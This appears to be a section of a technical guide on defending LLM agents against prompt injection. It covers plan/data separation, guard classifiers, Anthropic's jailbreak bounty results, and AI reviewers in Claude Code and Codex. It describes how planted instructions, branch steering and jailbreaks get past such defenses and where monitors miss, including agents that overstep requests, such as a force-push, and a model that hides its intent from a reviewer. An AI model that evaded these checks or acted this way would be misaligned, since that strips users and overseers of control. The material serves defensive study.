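The exception in step 5 is an example of endorsement, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines as letting less trusted data influence a protected decision. The corresponding exception for secrets is declassification, which releases restricted data when a policy authorizes it. Endorsements are safer when they are narrow. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a design in which each endorsement applies to a single field of a tool call. For example, a file path from an error log can fill the path field, but text from the same log can't mark the action as approved.

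### What the guarantee covers

However an attacker words the email, it can't make the agent call a tool that isn't already in the plan. A value from the email can reach a protected field only where a policy allows it. Both guarantees depend on correct labels, correct policies and an interpreter that handles every tool call.

A permitted action can still use a wrong value. If the customer has bought two kettles, the email could lead the quarantined model to pick the wrong order, and every check would pass. Santos-Grueiro also notes that a software fix can be wrong even when every field has proper authority. If the plan contains conditions, false information can also send the program down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and showed that it works against agents that operate a computer through its screen. Policies help little with these agents, because what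 a click does depends on what is on the screen.

The policies can contain errors. The refund policy in step 5 doesn't subtract earlier refunds, so it would let the shop refund the same kettle twice. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can write and maintain such policies.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful requests from the user. If an employee tells the agent to refund a friend's order without cause, the system treats this as a trusted instruction. It does the same with an attacker's text that an employee pastes into a request. Labels also don't show whether a customer is lying about the crack. Kolluri and colleagues add that the planning model can misread an honest request.

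The tracking may also have gaps. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter lost a label, for example when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text. They developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs that labels follow data through every step. The one leak the proofs allow is what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

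Labels can also disappear when data leaves the tracked program. If the refund agent saves part of an email to a file, a later session might read it back as trusted text. *Flowsh* (2026) addresses this by storing the labels with the files, so they survive a restart.

### The cost in completed tasks

Separation makes some legitimate work impossible. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the papers on CaMeL and FIDES (a similar system from Microsoft), report that it reduces task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the comparison with an undefended agent unfair to these systems, because it counts a task as failed if it would need a person's approval, while the undefended agent acts as though a person had approved everything.

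Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with its policy checks on and off, alongside their own agent, Randori, which they wrote in LLMbda. They used AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are more like refund work than most of the benchmark is. They ran each combination of the 16 tasks and nine attacks three times. The attack figures for CaMeL include only runs that finished.

| Design | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
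|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
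| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Turning on the policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks that CaMeL completed, but stopped the five attacks, out of 622, that had succeeded without them. For 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in the plan, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough. The experiment didn't include an undefended agent, so it can't show how many attacks the models would have resisted without any separation.

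Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without policy checks. Much of its task completion depends on endorsement, which lets the planning model mark certain untrusted data as acceptable when it writes the program, before it has read anything an attacker could have changed. Without endorsement, Randori completed five or six fewer of the 48 runs. It also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of its lead.

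Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one stored in the same place, so the system must either trust the file or refuse to pay from it. Randori refused when run without endorsement. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case in their tests and treated it as outside what the system is meant to prevent.

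The completion rates are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks. The 95% confidence interval for CaMeL's 37.5% rate extends almost 27 percentage points either way. Another system, TypeGuard, showed a similar loss on AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks, where it completed 15 of 21 without its policies and 8 of 21 with them. CaMeL completed 7 of 21 under the same conditions.

Separation also requires some preparation. CaMeL's planner writes the code that handles a tool's results before seeing any, so it needs a description of their exact format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information. Adding it takes developers a modest amount of work, once for each set of tools.

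### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The losses are greatest when the agent can't know the next step until it has read something. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain, and data-dependent otherwise. "Refund the order in this ticket" is close to data-independent, while "Do whatever this customer needs" is data-dependent.

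Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). All 60 tasks in the paper's own benchmark, also called AgentDyn, require this, and each also requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction it finds during the task, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. With the CaMeL defense, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any of these tasks. Without a defense, three of the models completed between 52% and 60%, and the fourth completed 10%.

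A system that can't revise its plan will almost inevitably score zero on a benchmark where every task requires a revision. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so no person could help when a task was blocked. The score of zero shows that a fixed plan doesn't suit this kind of work, but it doesn't show how much of a given company's work is like this.

FIDES is more flexible. Its planner chooses one step at a time and sees untrusted results only as variable names, but it can open a variable when it needs the contents. Everything the planner does after opening one is treated as untrusted, so the policy blocks most consequential actions. With policy checks on, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1 reasoning model.

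Another approach is to plan for many possibilities in advance. Foerster and colleagues did this for agents that use a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The system, which left out policies on data flow, kept up to 57% of the leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

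Some researchers accept the loss of flexibility. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A refund desk can work within that restriction. Nearly every request follows the same steps, so the shop could write the five-line program by hand and use a model only to extract the order number and amount. An employee would handle unusual emails, such as one from a customer whose card has since been closed.

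### When the system asks a person

When a policy doesn't allow a tool call, the system can refuse it or ask a person to approve it. CaMeL, for example, can ask the user to approve an email to an unknown address. This requires fewer approvals than asking before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini model. An agent without labels needed about 48 across the tasks it completed. Adding labels and policy checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. The share of tasks completed without any approval rose from 24% to 36% with labels and policy checks, and to 50% with FIDES.

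Kolluri and colleagues also built an agent called Prudentia, which takes the policies into account as it plans and completed 59% of tasks without approval. It can ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. In their example, an email lists ten jobs, each needing a restricted tool, and a person can either approve ten calls or endorse the email once. Endorsing the email saves time, but if the person overlooks a line planted among the jobs, the agent will trust that line too.

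These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the person approves every request. The claim that no attack succeeds depends on the same person noticing and refusing a malicious request. Code decides when the system asks, so an attacker can't prevent the question but might influence what the person sees in it. Kolluri and colleagues left the design of the approval screen to future work, but they suggest showing where the data came from and whether it is trusted.

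The guarantee therefore does not cover actions that a person approves. Willison expects approval fatigue, with users learning to click "OK" as fast as possible. An employee at the refund desk who has seen fifty honest requests to send a refund to a replacement card may approve the fifty-first without checking whose card it is. The shop can reduce that risk by turning common exceptions into rules, such as allowing a replacement card only after the customer confirms it through their account.

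## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Separating reading from acting limits what a planted instruction can do, but it doesn't screen the text itself. The refund agent could still receive a threat against a courier or send a reply that contains another customer's address. Classifiers suit this screening better than rules that try to list every way of writing such things, because a trained model can score wordings that nobody listed.

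### From a written policy to a score

A developer starts with a written policy on what to allow and what to block. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Under the one described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents.

The developer then needs examples from both sides of that line. People can label real messages, or a language model can write synthetic examples from the policy, as Anthropic's does. Synthetic examples can cover dangers that rarely appear in real traffic, but they may not resemble what users write. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels.

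Many open guard models, which anyone can download and run, are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The probability the model assigns to "unsafe" is its score. Some apply a fixed list of harmful categories. Others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the operator's policy as input with each message, so the operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe a small classifier, with 0.3 billion parameters, that can check a prompt and its response in a single pass. In its developers' tests on five prompt benchmarks, it had an average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale up to 100, of 87.7. The best of six much larger models averaged 89.4, but the small classifier ran faster.

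### Choosing the threshold

Operators usually set the blocking threshold by first deciding what share of harmless messages they are willing to block. They then score a large sample of harmless messages and choose the threshold so that only this share scores above it.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) uses this method with 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how two open guard models performed at different budgets. The harmful test cases are 344 requests that a chat model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more mildly, so the guard was the only protection left.

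| False-block budget | Harmless messages blocked per 10,000 | Missed by WildGuard | Missed by Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 87% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 64% | 88% |
| 1% | 100 | 51% | 71% |
| 2% | 200 | 39% | 48% |
| 5% | 500 | 23% | 30% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 11% | 25% |

Each further reduction in misses requires blocking more harmless messages than the last. Raising the share of harmless messages WildGuard may block from 1% to 2% blocks 100 more of them per 10,000 and catches 44 more of the 344 requests. Raising it from 5% to 10% blocks 500 more per 10,000 and catches only 41 more requests. A shop that rejects every flagged email might choose one of the low percentages near the top of the table, while a shop that sends flagged emails to a second check can choose a higher one.

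A threshold set on one kind of traffic may not suit another. Karne's 1% thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the harmless prompts in a second public collection. The refund shop should therefore set its threshold on its own past emails, and it needs many of them. At a flag rate of 0.1%, only ten emails in a sample of 10,000 fall above the threshold, so a few odd ones could shift it noticeably.

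Vendors often summarize a classifier by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, so it can hide poor performance at the strict thresholds that operators use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-block rate. A buyer should ask for the miss rate at the false-block rate they plan to accept.

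### Screening the question, the answer or both

An input classifier reads only the user's message, so it can't determine whether the model would have refused anyway. An output classifier reads only the model's answer. It can catch a harmful answer to an innocent question, but it lacks the context sometimes needed to understand the answer. If someone asks the refund agent whether a named customer still lives at 14 Mill Lane, the reply "Yes, that's the current address" looks harmless by itself.

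An exchange classifier reads the question and answer together. It would have both halves of the Mill Lane conversation, but it would still need to check whether the person asking was that customer. It also uses more compute than a small output classifier, because a model large enough to judge the question has to process the answer too.

Harmful responses can be harder to detect than adversarial prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compared its input and output guards on several benchmarks. The gap between them was widest on WildGuardTest, where the input guard easily flagged adversarial prompts but the output guard missed many harmful responses.

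### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chat services usually display an answer as the model produces it. A check on the complete answer would come too late, so a streaming classifier scores the text as it grows. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a design that sends the user's prompt to the assistant and the classifier at the same time. If the classifier labels the prompt unsafe, the surrounding software can end the conversation. Otherwise the classifier receives each new token as the assistant writes it and labels it safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

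*FreoStream* (2026) points out that a streaming guard, which checks an answer as it is being generated, has to work without the text still to come. An answer that begins "To open the battery, first" could lead to a safe repair or a fire. Blocking at the first doubtful score would stop many harmless answers, so some developers require stronger or repeated evidence. The base guard in HaloGuard 2.0 flags an answer after one score of at least 0.91, or three in a row of at least 0.86.

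Streaming guards may still stop an answer too soon. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked where unsafe content began in 300 answers, and two rival guards that score every token tended to intervene before that point. Checking whole sentences gives a guard more context. *SentGuard* (2026) reports catching 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but its guard also stopped 7.41% of safe ones.

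The refund agent replies by email, so the shop can avoid this problem by checking each complete reply before sending it.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a classifier system in use. The system protects Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It covers one narrow area, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in that area.

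Anthropic's first system, from 2025, had separate input and output classifiers. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Further testing found attacks that got past both classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, made by fine-tuning a small Claude model. It checks the prompt first and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the main model writes it. This version cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers, so the team looked for ways to make it cheaper.

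### The cost of a cascade

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costlier check on what the first one flags. Its cost per exchange is:

total cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

In the team's first cascade, the first-stage model cost about one third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second stage on every exchange (0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43). The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or about 77%, so passing on fewer exchanges would save little. A large further saving requires a cheaper first stage.

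Adding the first stage seems to have reduced compute by less than the calculated factor of 2.3. The new cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but the newer second-stage model alone would have used three times less, so the first stage accounted for a reduction of about 1.8 times.

A cascade blocks a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it, but it misses a dangerous one if either stage passes it. Designers therefore give the first stage a low threshold and accept many false alarms from it. Cunningham and colleagues set their first-stage threshold to flag the vast majority of their past attack examples. Anthropic's coding agent applies a similar two-stage check to actions.

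The first stage can also send any case it is unsure about to the next stage, whether it leans toward blocking or allowing it. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes such a cascade. Chen chose the confidence threshold on held-out data, with an extra penalty for blocking harmless questions and a limit on the average delay. In a live test, the first stage settled 123 of 130 questions.

### A probe inside the model

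For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first-stage model with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The protected model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

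The probe is harder to train than to run, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token. If a harmful answer has a harmless opening, simple training teaches the probe to score that opening as harmful wherever it appears. To avoid this, the team averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a block, and gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. Fewer attacks succeeded with both changes than with either one alone.

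The finished system runs the probe on every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the external classifier. It then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of about 0.055, one eighth of the earlier 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction the team reports. The whole system uses about one fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier, although a factor of three comes from the newer second-stage model and a faster pipeline. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

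A probe is only partly an external safeguard. Its threshold and the decision to block are outside the model, but it relies on the model's own activations. If those activations barely reflect that a request is harmful, the probe has little to detect. Karne found this pattern in another model. At a 1% false-block rate, two probes caught 67% and 71% of the mildly worded harmful requests that the model refused, but only 21% and 22% of those it answered.

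Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's errors were more independent of the main classifier's than a second external classifier's would have been, so combining the probe with the main classifier stopped more attacks. Karne saw little benefit from combining monitors. Under a shared 1% limit on false blocks, averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair out of 21. The difference may come from training. Anthropic trained its probe and classifier on one narrow policy with a large set of examples, while Karne trained probes on general harmfulness with 3,000 prompts.

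Chen points out that a probe works only with the model it was trained on and requires access to that model's activations. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't build one, but a company that runs its own model can. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar design, with a probe-like first stage and an external model that examines what the first stage flags.

### What the attack tests found

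Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each version. Testers were given access to the protected model and eight weapons-related questions, and could earn up to $35,000 for a strategy that worked on all eight. Language models graded the answers against a list of key facts. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from an unprotected model. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight.

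| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

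The final system had the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, and about 1,700 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. However, that rate is based on only one vulnerability, so it is imprecise. If discoveries occur at random, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 queries, above the measured rate for the oldest system. The team also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The evidence for the savings in computing is much stronger than the evidence for the security ranking.

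The best-known result is the fall in refused production traffic from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the published figure for the 2025 system. The team measured the 0.05% by running the new system in the background for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. When the team rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new architecture. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. All of these figures include correct refusals, so the false-block rate is probably a little lower.

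Determined attackers have got past classifiers of this kind, including experts who found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version outside the reward program.

### How accurate open guard models are

Most companies can't use Anthropic's classifiers for their own models, so they choose among open guard models. These do well on plainly harmful requests. In Karne's tests at a 1% false-block rate, three of four guards flagged 94% to 99% of 647 bluntly worded harmful requests, and the fourth, gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged 76%.

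Much of that performance adds no protection, because the chat model itself refuses nearly all blunt requests. It answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded mildly. Of those 340, Llama Guard 3 caught 4%, Qwen3Guard 26%, WildGuard 47% and gpt-oss-safeguard 55%. Testers should therefore first identify the harmful requests their own model answers, then measure the guard's miss rate on those.

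The rate of false blocks depends heavily on subject matter. Guards rarely raise false alarms on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and programming. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged an average of 0.06% of questions and 0.07% of answers on such tasks. Guards make more mistakes on harmless text that sounds dangerous. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper by the developers of a competing guard, tested harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%, though the higher figure represents only four prompts.

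Classifiers can wrongly flag far more legitimate text in specialized fields. Chen tested a small decision model on 238 legitimate questions about Chinese law and compliance, many of which mentioned crimes. It wrongly flagged 85 of them, or 35.71%. After training on similar questions, it flagged only one. The training also lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar safety questions from 60.33% to 56.81%, but mixing general examples back in raised that accuracy to at least 64%. The refund shop could face the same problem with honest complaints about kettles that caught fire or blades that cut someone, so it should include such emails when it trains or tests a classifier.

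Training a classifier to catch more harmful requests can make it flag more harmless ones. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at several levels of directness. The classifier then caught 89% of the mildly worded harmful requests that the chat model answered, up from 24%. But it also flagged 9.4% of harmless questions containing a violent word, such as how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4%. Adding harmless examples with such words, along with a penalty for changing the scores of harmless text, lowered that rate to 4.8%. In general, if a style of wording appears only in the harmful training examples, the classifier learns to treat that style as a sign of harm.

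Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, but it judged 91.0% of prompts from public sources correctly and only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The models may have seen the public prompts in training, or the new prompts may have been harder. In either case, a score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how well a guard model will handle new attacks.

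Adding a detector for unusual text may help a guard classifier catch unfamiliar unsafe cases. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a guard caught 38.8% of these cases at a 1% false-block rate. With a detector that measures distance from familiar examples, it caught 44.8%, but it also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6%. Operators can use such detectors if they have examples of all the ordinary traffic they expect, including rare languages.

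### Content and permission

A content classifier looks for harmful text, and "Refund $75 to the original card" contains none, whether or not anyone has authorized the refund. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark that tests whether automated checks take permission into account.

Each of its 50 scenarios keeps one action fixed and changes only the evidence about whether it is permitted. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee's delegated authority is active but forbidden after someone withdraws it. Three people with security experience labeled every case. The main test has 80 permitted and 80 forbidden cases, so a check that always allows or always blocks gets half of them right.

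| Check | Forbidden actions allowed, of 80 | Permitted actions completed, of 80 | No usable answer, of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, fixed content categories | 72 | 80 | 0 |
| Nemotron, given the policy | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Granite Guardian, given the policy | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, given the policy | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, given the policy | 0 | 80 | 0 |
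| Qwen3.5-27B, given the policy | 0 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions because its categories cover harmful content, not actions taken without permission. Jing and colleagues included it as a control, so the result doesn't mean it fails at its intended job. Two models that received the written policy made no errors, but Nemotron also received it and allowed 58 forbidden actions, so a written policy helps only if the model can apply it.

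The scenarios are fairly easy for the best models. A harder test used 1,215 requests from published examples of access-control software. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them, while gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Requiring both models to approve each request blocked the one forbidden request that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed, but also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

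A check can also appear strict because it is broken. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed report in a set format, it allowed no forbidden actions. But 125 of its 160 answers were unusable, and the system blocked any action without a usable answer, so only 10 of the 80 permitted actions went ahead. Forcing the output into a valid format raised this to 71, and the model still allowed no forbidden actions. Both versions would have scored perfectly on a count of forbidden actions alone.

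The correct answers in the harder test came from the access-control software, which is ordinary code. If the refund shop already records who may approve which refunds, its refund service can look up the permission directly. A model then only has to judge permissions written in prose, such as a manager's email allowing a colleague to approve refunds for the week.

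## AI reviewers that approve or block actions

Checking whether an action is authorized means comparing it with what the user asked for. Coding agents used to leave this comparison to their users by asking them to approve each risky command. Claude Code's users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic, and some turn them off. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with attacks planted in the material they work with. The attacks succeeded 29.2% of the time with confirmations on and 95.6% of the time with them off.

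An AI reviewer makes these approval decisions in the user's place. The two best-documented examples are auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Auto mode launched on March 24, 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). OpenAI released Auto-review a month later, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

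According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, new interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode, usually with Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer. Unattended runs start in manual mode, which refuses any action that needs approval unless the operator has arranged a way to grant it. In Codex, by contrast, the user is the default reviewer and has to turn on Auto-review, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026).

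### Which actions skip review

Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval. If no rule covers the action, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, apart from a few protected ones. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests.

Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. It keeps narrow permissions, such as one to run a project's tests. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a command with a harmful argument that the rule's author didn't foresee. Users can instead send almost every shell command to the reviewer, which delays each one.

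In Codex, the reviewer handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as reaching a blocked website or editing a file elsewhere on the computer. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, recommends adjusting the sandbox rather than teaching the reviewer to approve those actions.

An action that skips review can still do harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, which used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that test and says many of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewer. At the refund desk, looking up an order could skip review, but issuing a refund should not.

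### What the reviewer receives

Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's commentary and the results of its tool calls from the reviewer's input.

It removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and it removes tool results because they can carry planted instructions. For example, the refund agent might write, "The customer has already confirmed the new account." A reviewer that reads this comment might approve the payment, but one that receives only the shop's request and the proposed payment has no reason to believe the account was confirmed.

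When Anthropic added the commentary and tool results, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went too far. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that users had plainly requested.

Without seeing tool results, the reviewer can't always tell what an action will affect. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Claude Code now uses ordinary code to fill one such gap. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the program checks for them and reports the result to the reviewer.

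Codex's reviewer receives more, including tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, but rarely does. This access gives it more evidence about the target of an action, but also exposes it to any instructions planted in that evidence.

Agents that delegate work need extra checks. The second agent receives its task as a user request, so everything in the task appears authorized. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before handing it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison, and reviews the second agent's work at the end.

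### The two-stage decision

Auto mode's reviewer decides in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes or no. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same input with an instruction to reason before deciding. The second call can reuse most of the first call's computation because only the final instruction changes.

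Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real actions that overstepped | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

As in any cascade, the second stage can't catch what the first one missed. It reverses most of the false blocks but also some correct ones, so the miss rate rises. The first stage would still be hard to use alone. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, only about one in 90 of the first stage's blocks would be correct, compared with about one in six for both stages together.

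The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. Nine of 52 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they are realistic but may leave out harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A reviewer at the refund desk could make the same mistake by treating an employee's message, "sort this customer out", as approval for a $180 goodwill payment proposed by the agent.

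Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all prompts, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

### OpenAI's figures and cautions

OpenAI reports Auto-review's recall, the share of dangerous actions that it denies. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic cases in which the agent did more than the user wanted (a miss rate of 9.7%) and 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections (a miss rate of 0.7%).

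The second figure covers only attacks that run external code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because the actions weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Auto-review also scored 96.1% on the hard version of the MonitoringBench test, which counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. This is easier than stopping the particular action that does the harm.

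Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If the users were right to approve all of them, its false-block rate was about 0.9%. Approval fatigue makes that doubtful, so some of the blocks may have been correct.

In OpenAI's attack tests, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security and shouldn't serve as protection against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

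### What happens after a block

A block usually doesn't end the task. Claude Code gives the agent a reason, often just the name of the matched rule, and tells it to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. Codex returns the reviewer's explanation and tells the agent not to pursue the same result by indirect means. If the agent has no safer option, it must stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

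Both products also limit repeated blocks, in case an agent keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in the session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| With a user present | Pauses auto mode and asks the user | Ends the agent's current turn with a warning |
| Reviewer gives no usable answer | Blocks the action | Reports a timeout separately and tells the agent it doesn't prove the action unsafe |

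A long Claude Code session can reach the limit of 20 blocked actions through mistaken blocks alone. If 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked, this would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

The limit no longer stops every unattended run. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run at the limit because there was nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, it now blocks the action but lets the agent continue. An operator who wants repeated blocks to stop an overnight run must therefore arrange that separately. The refund shop could have its own software close the session after three blocks and put the ticket in an employee's queue.

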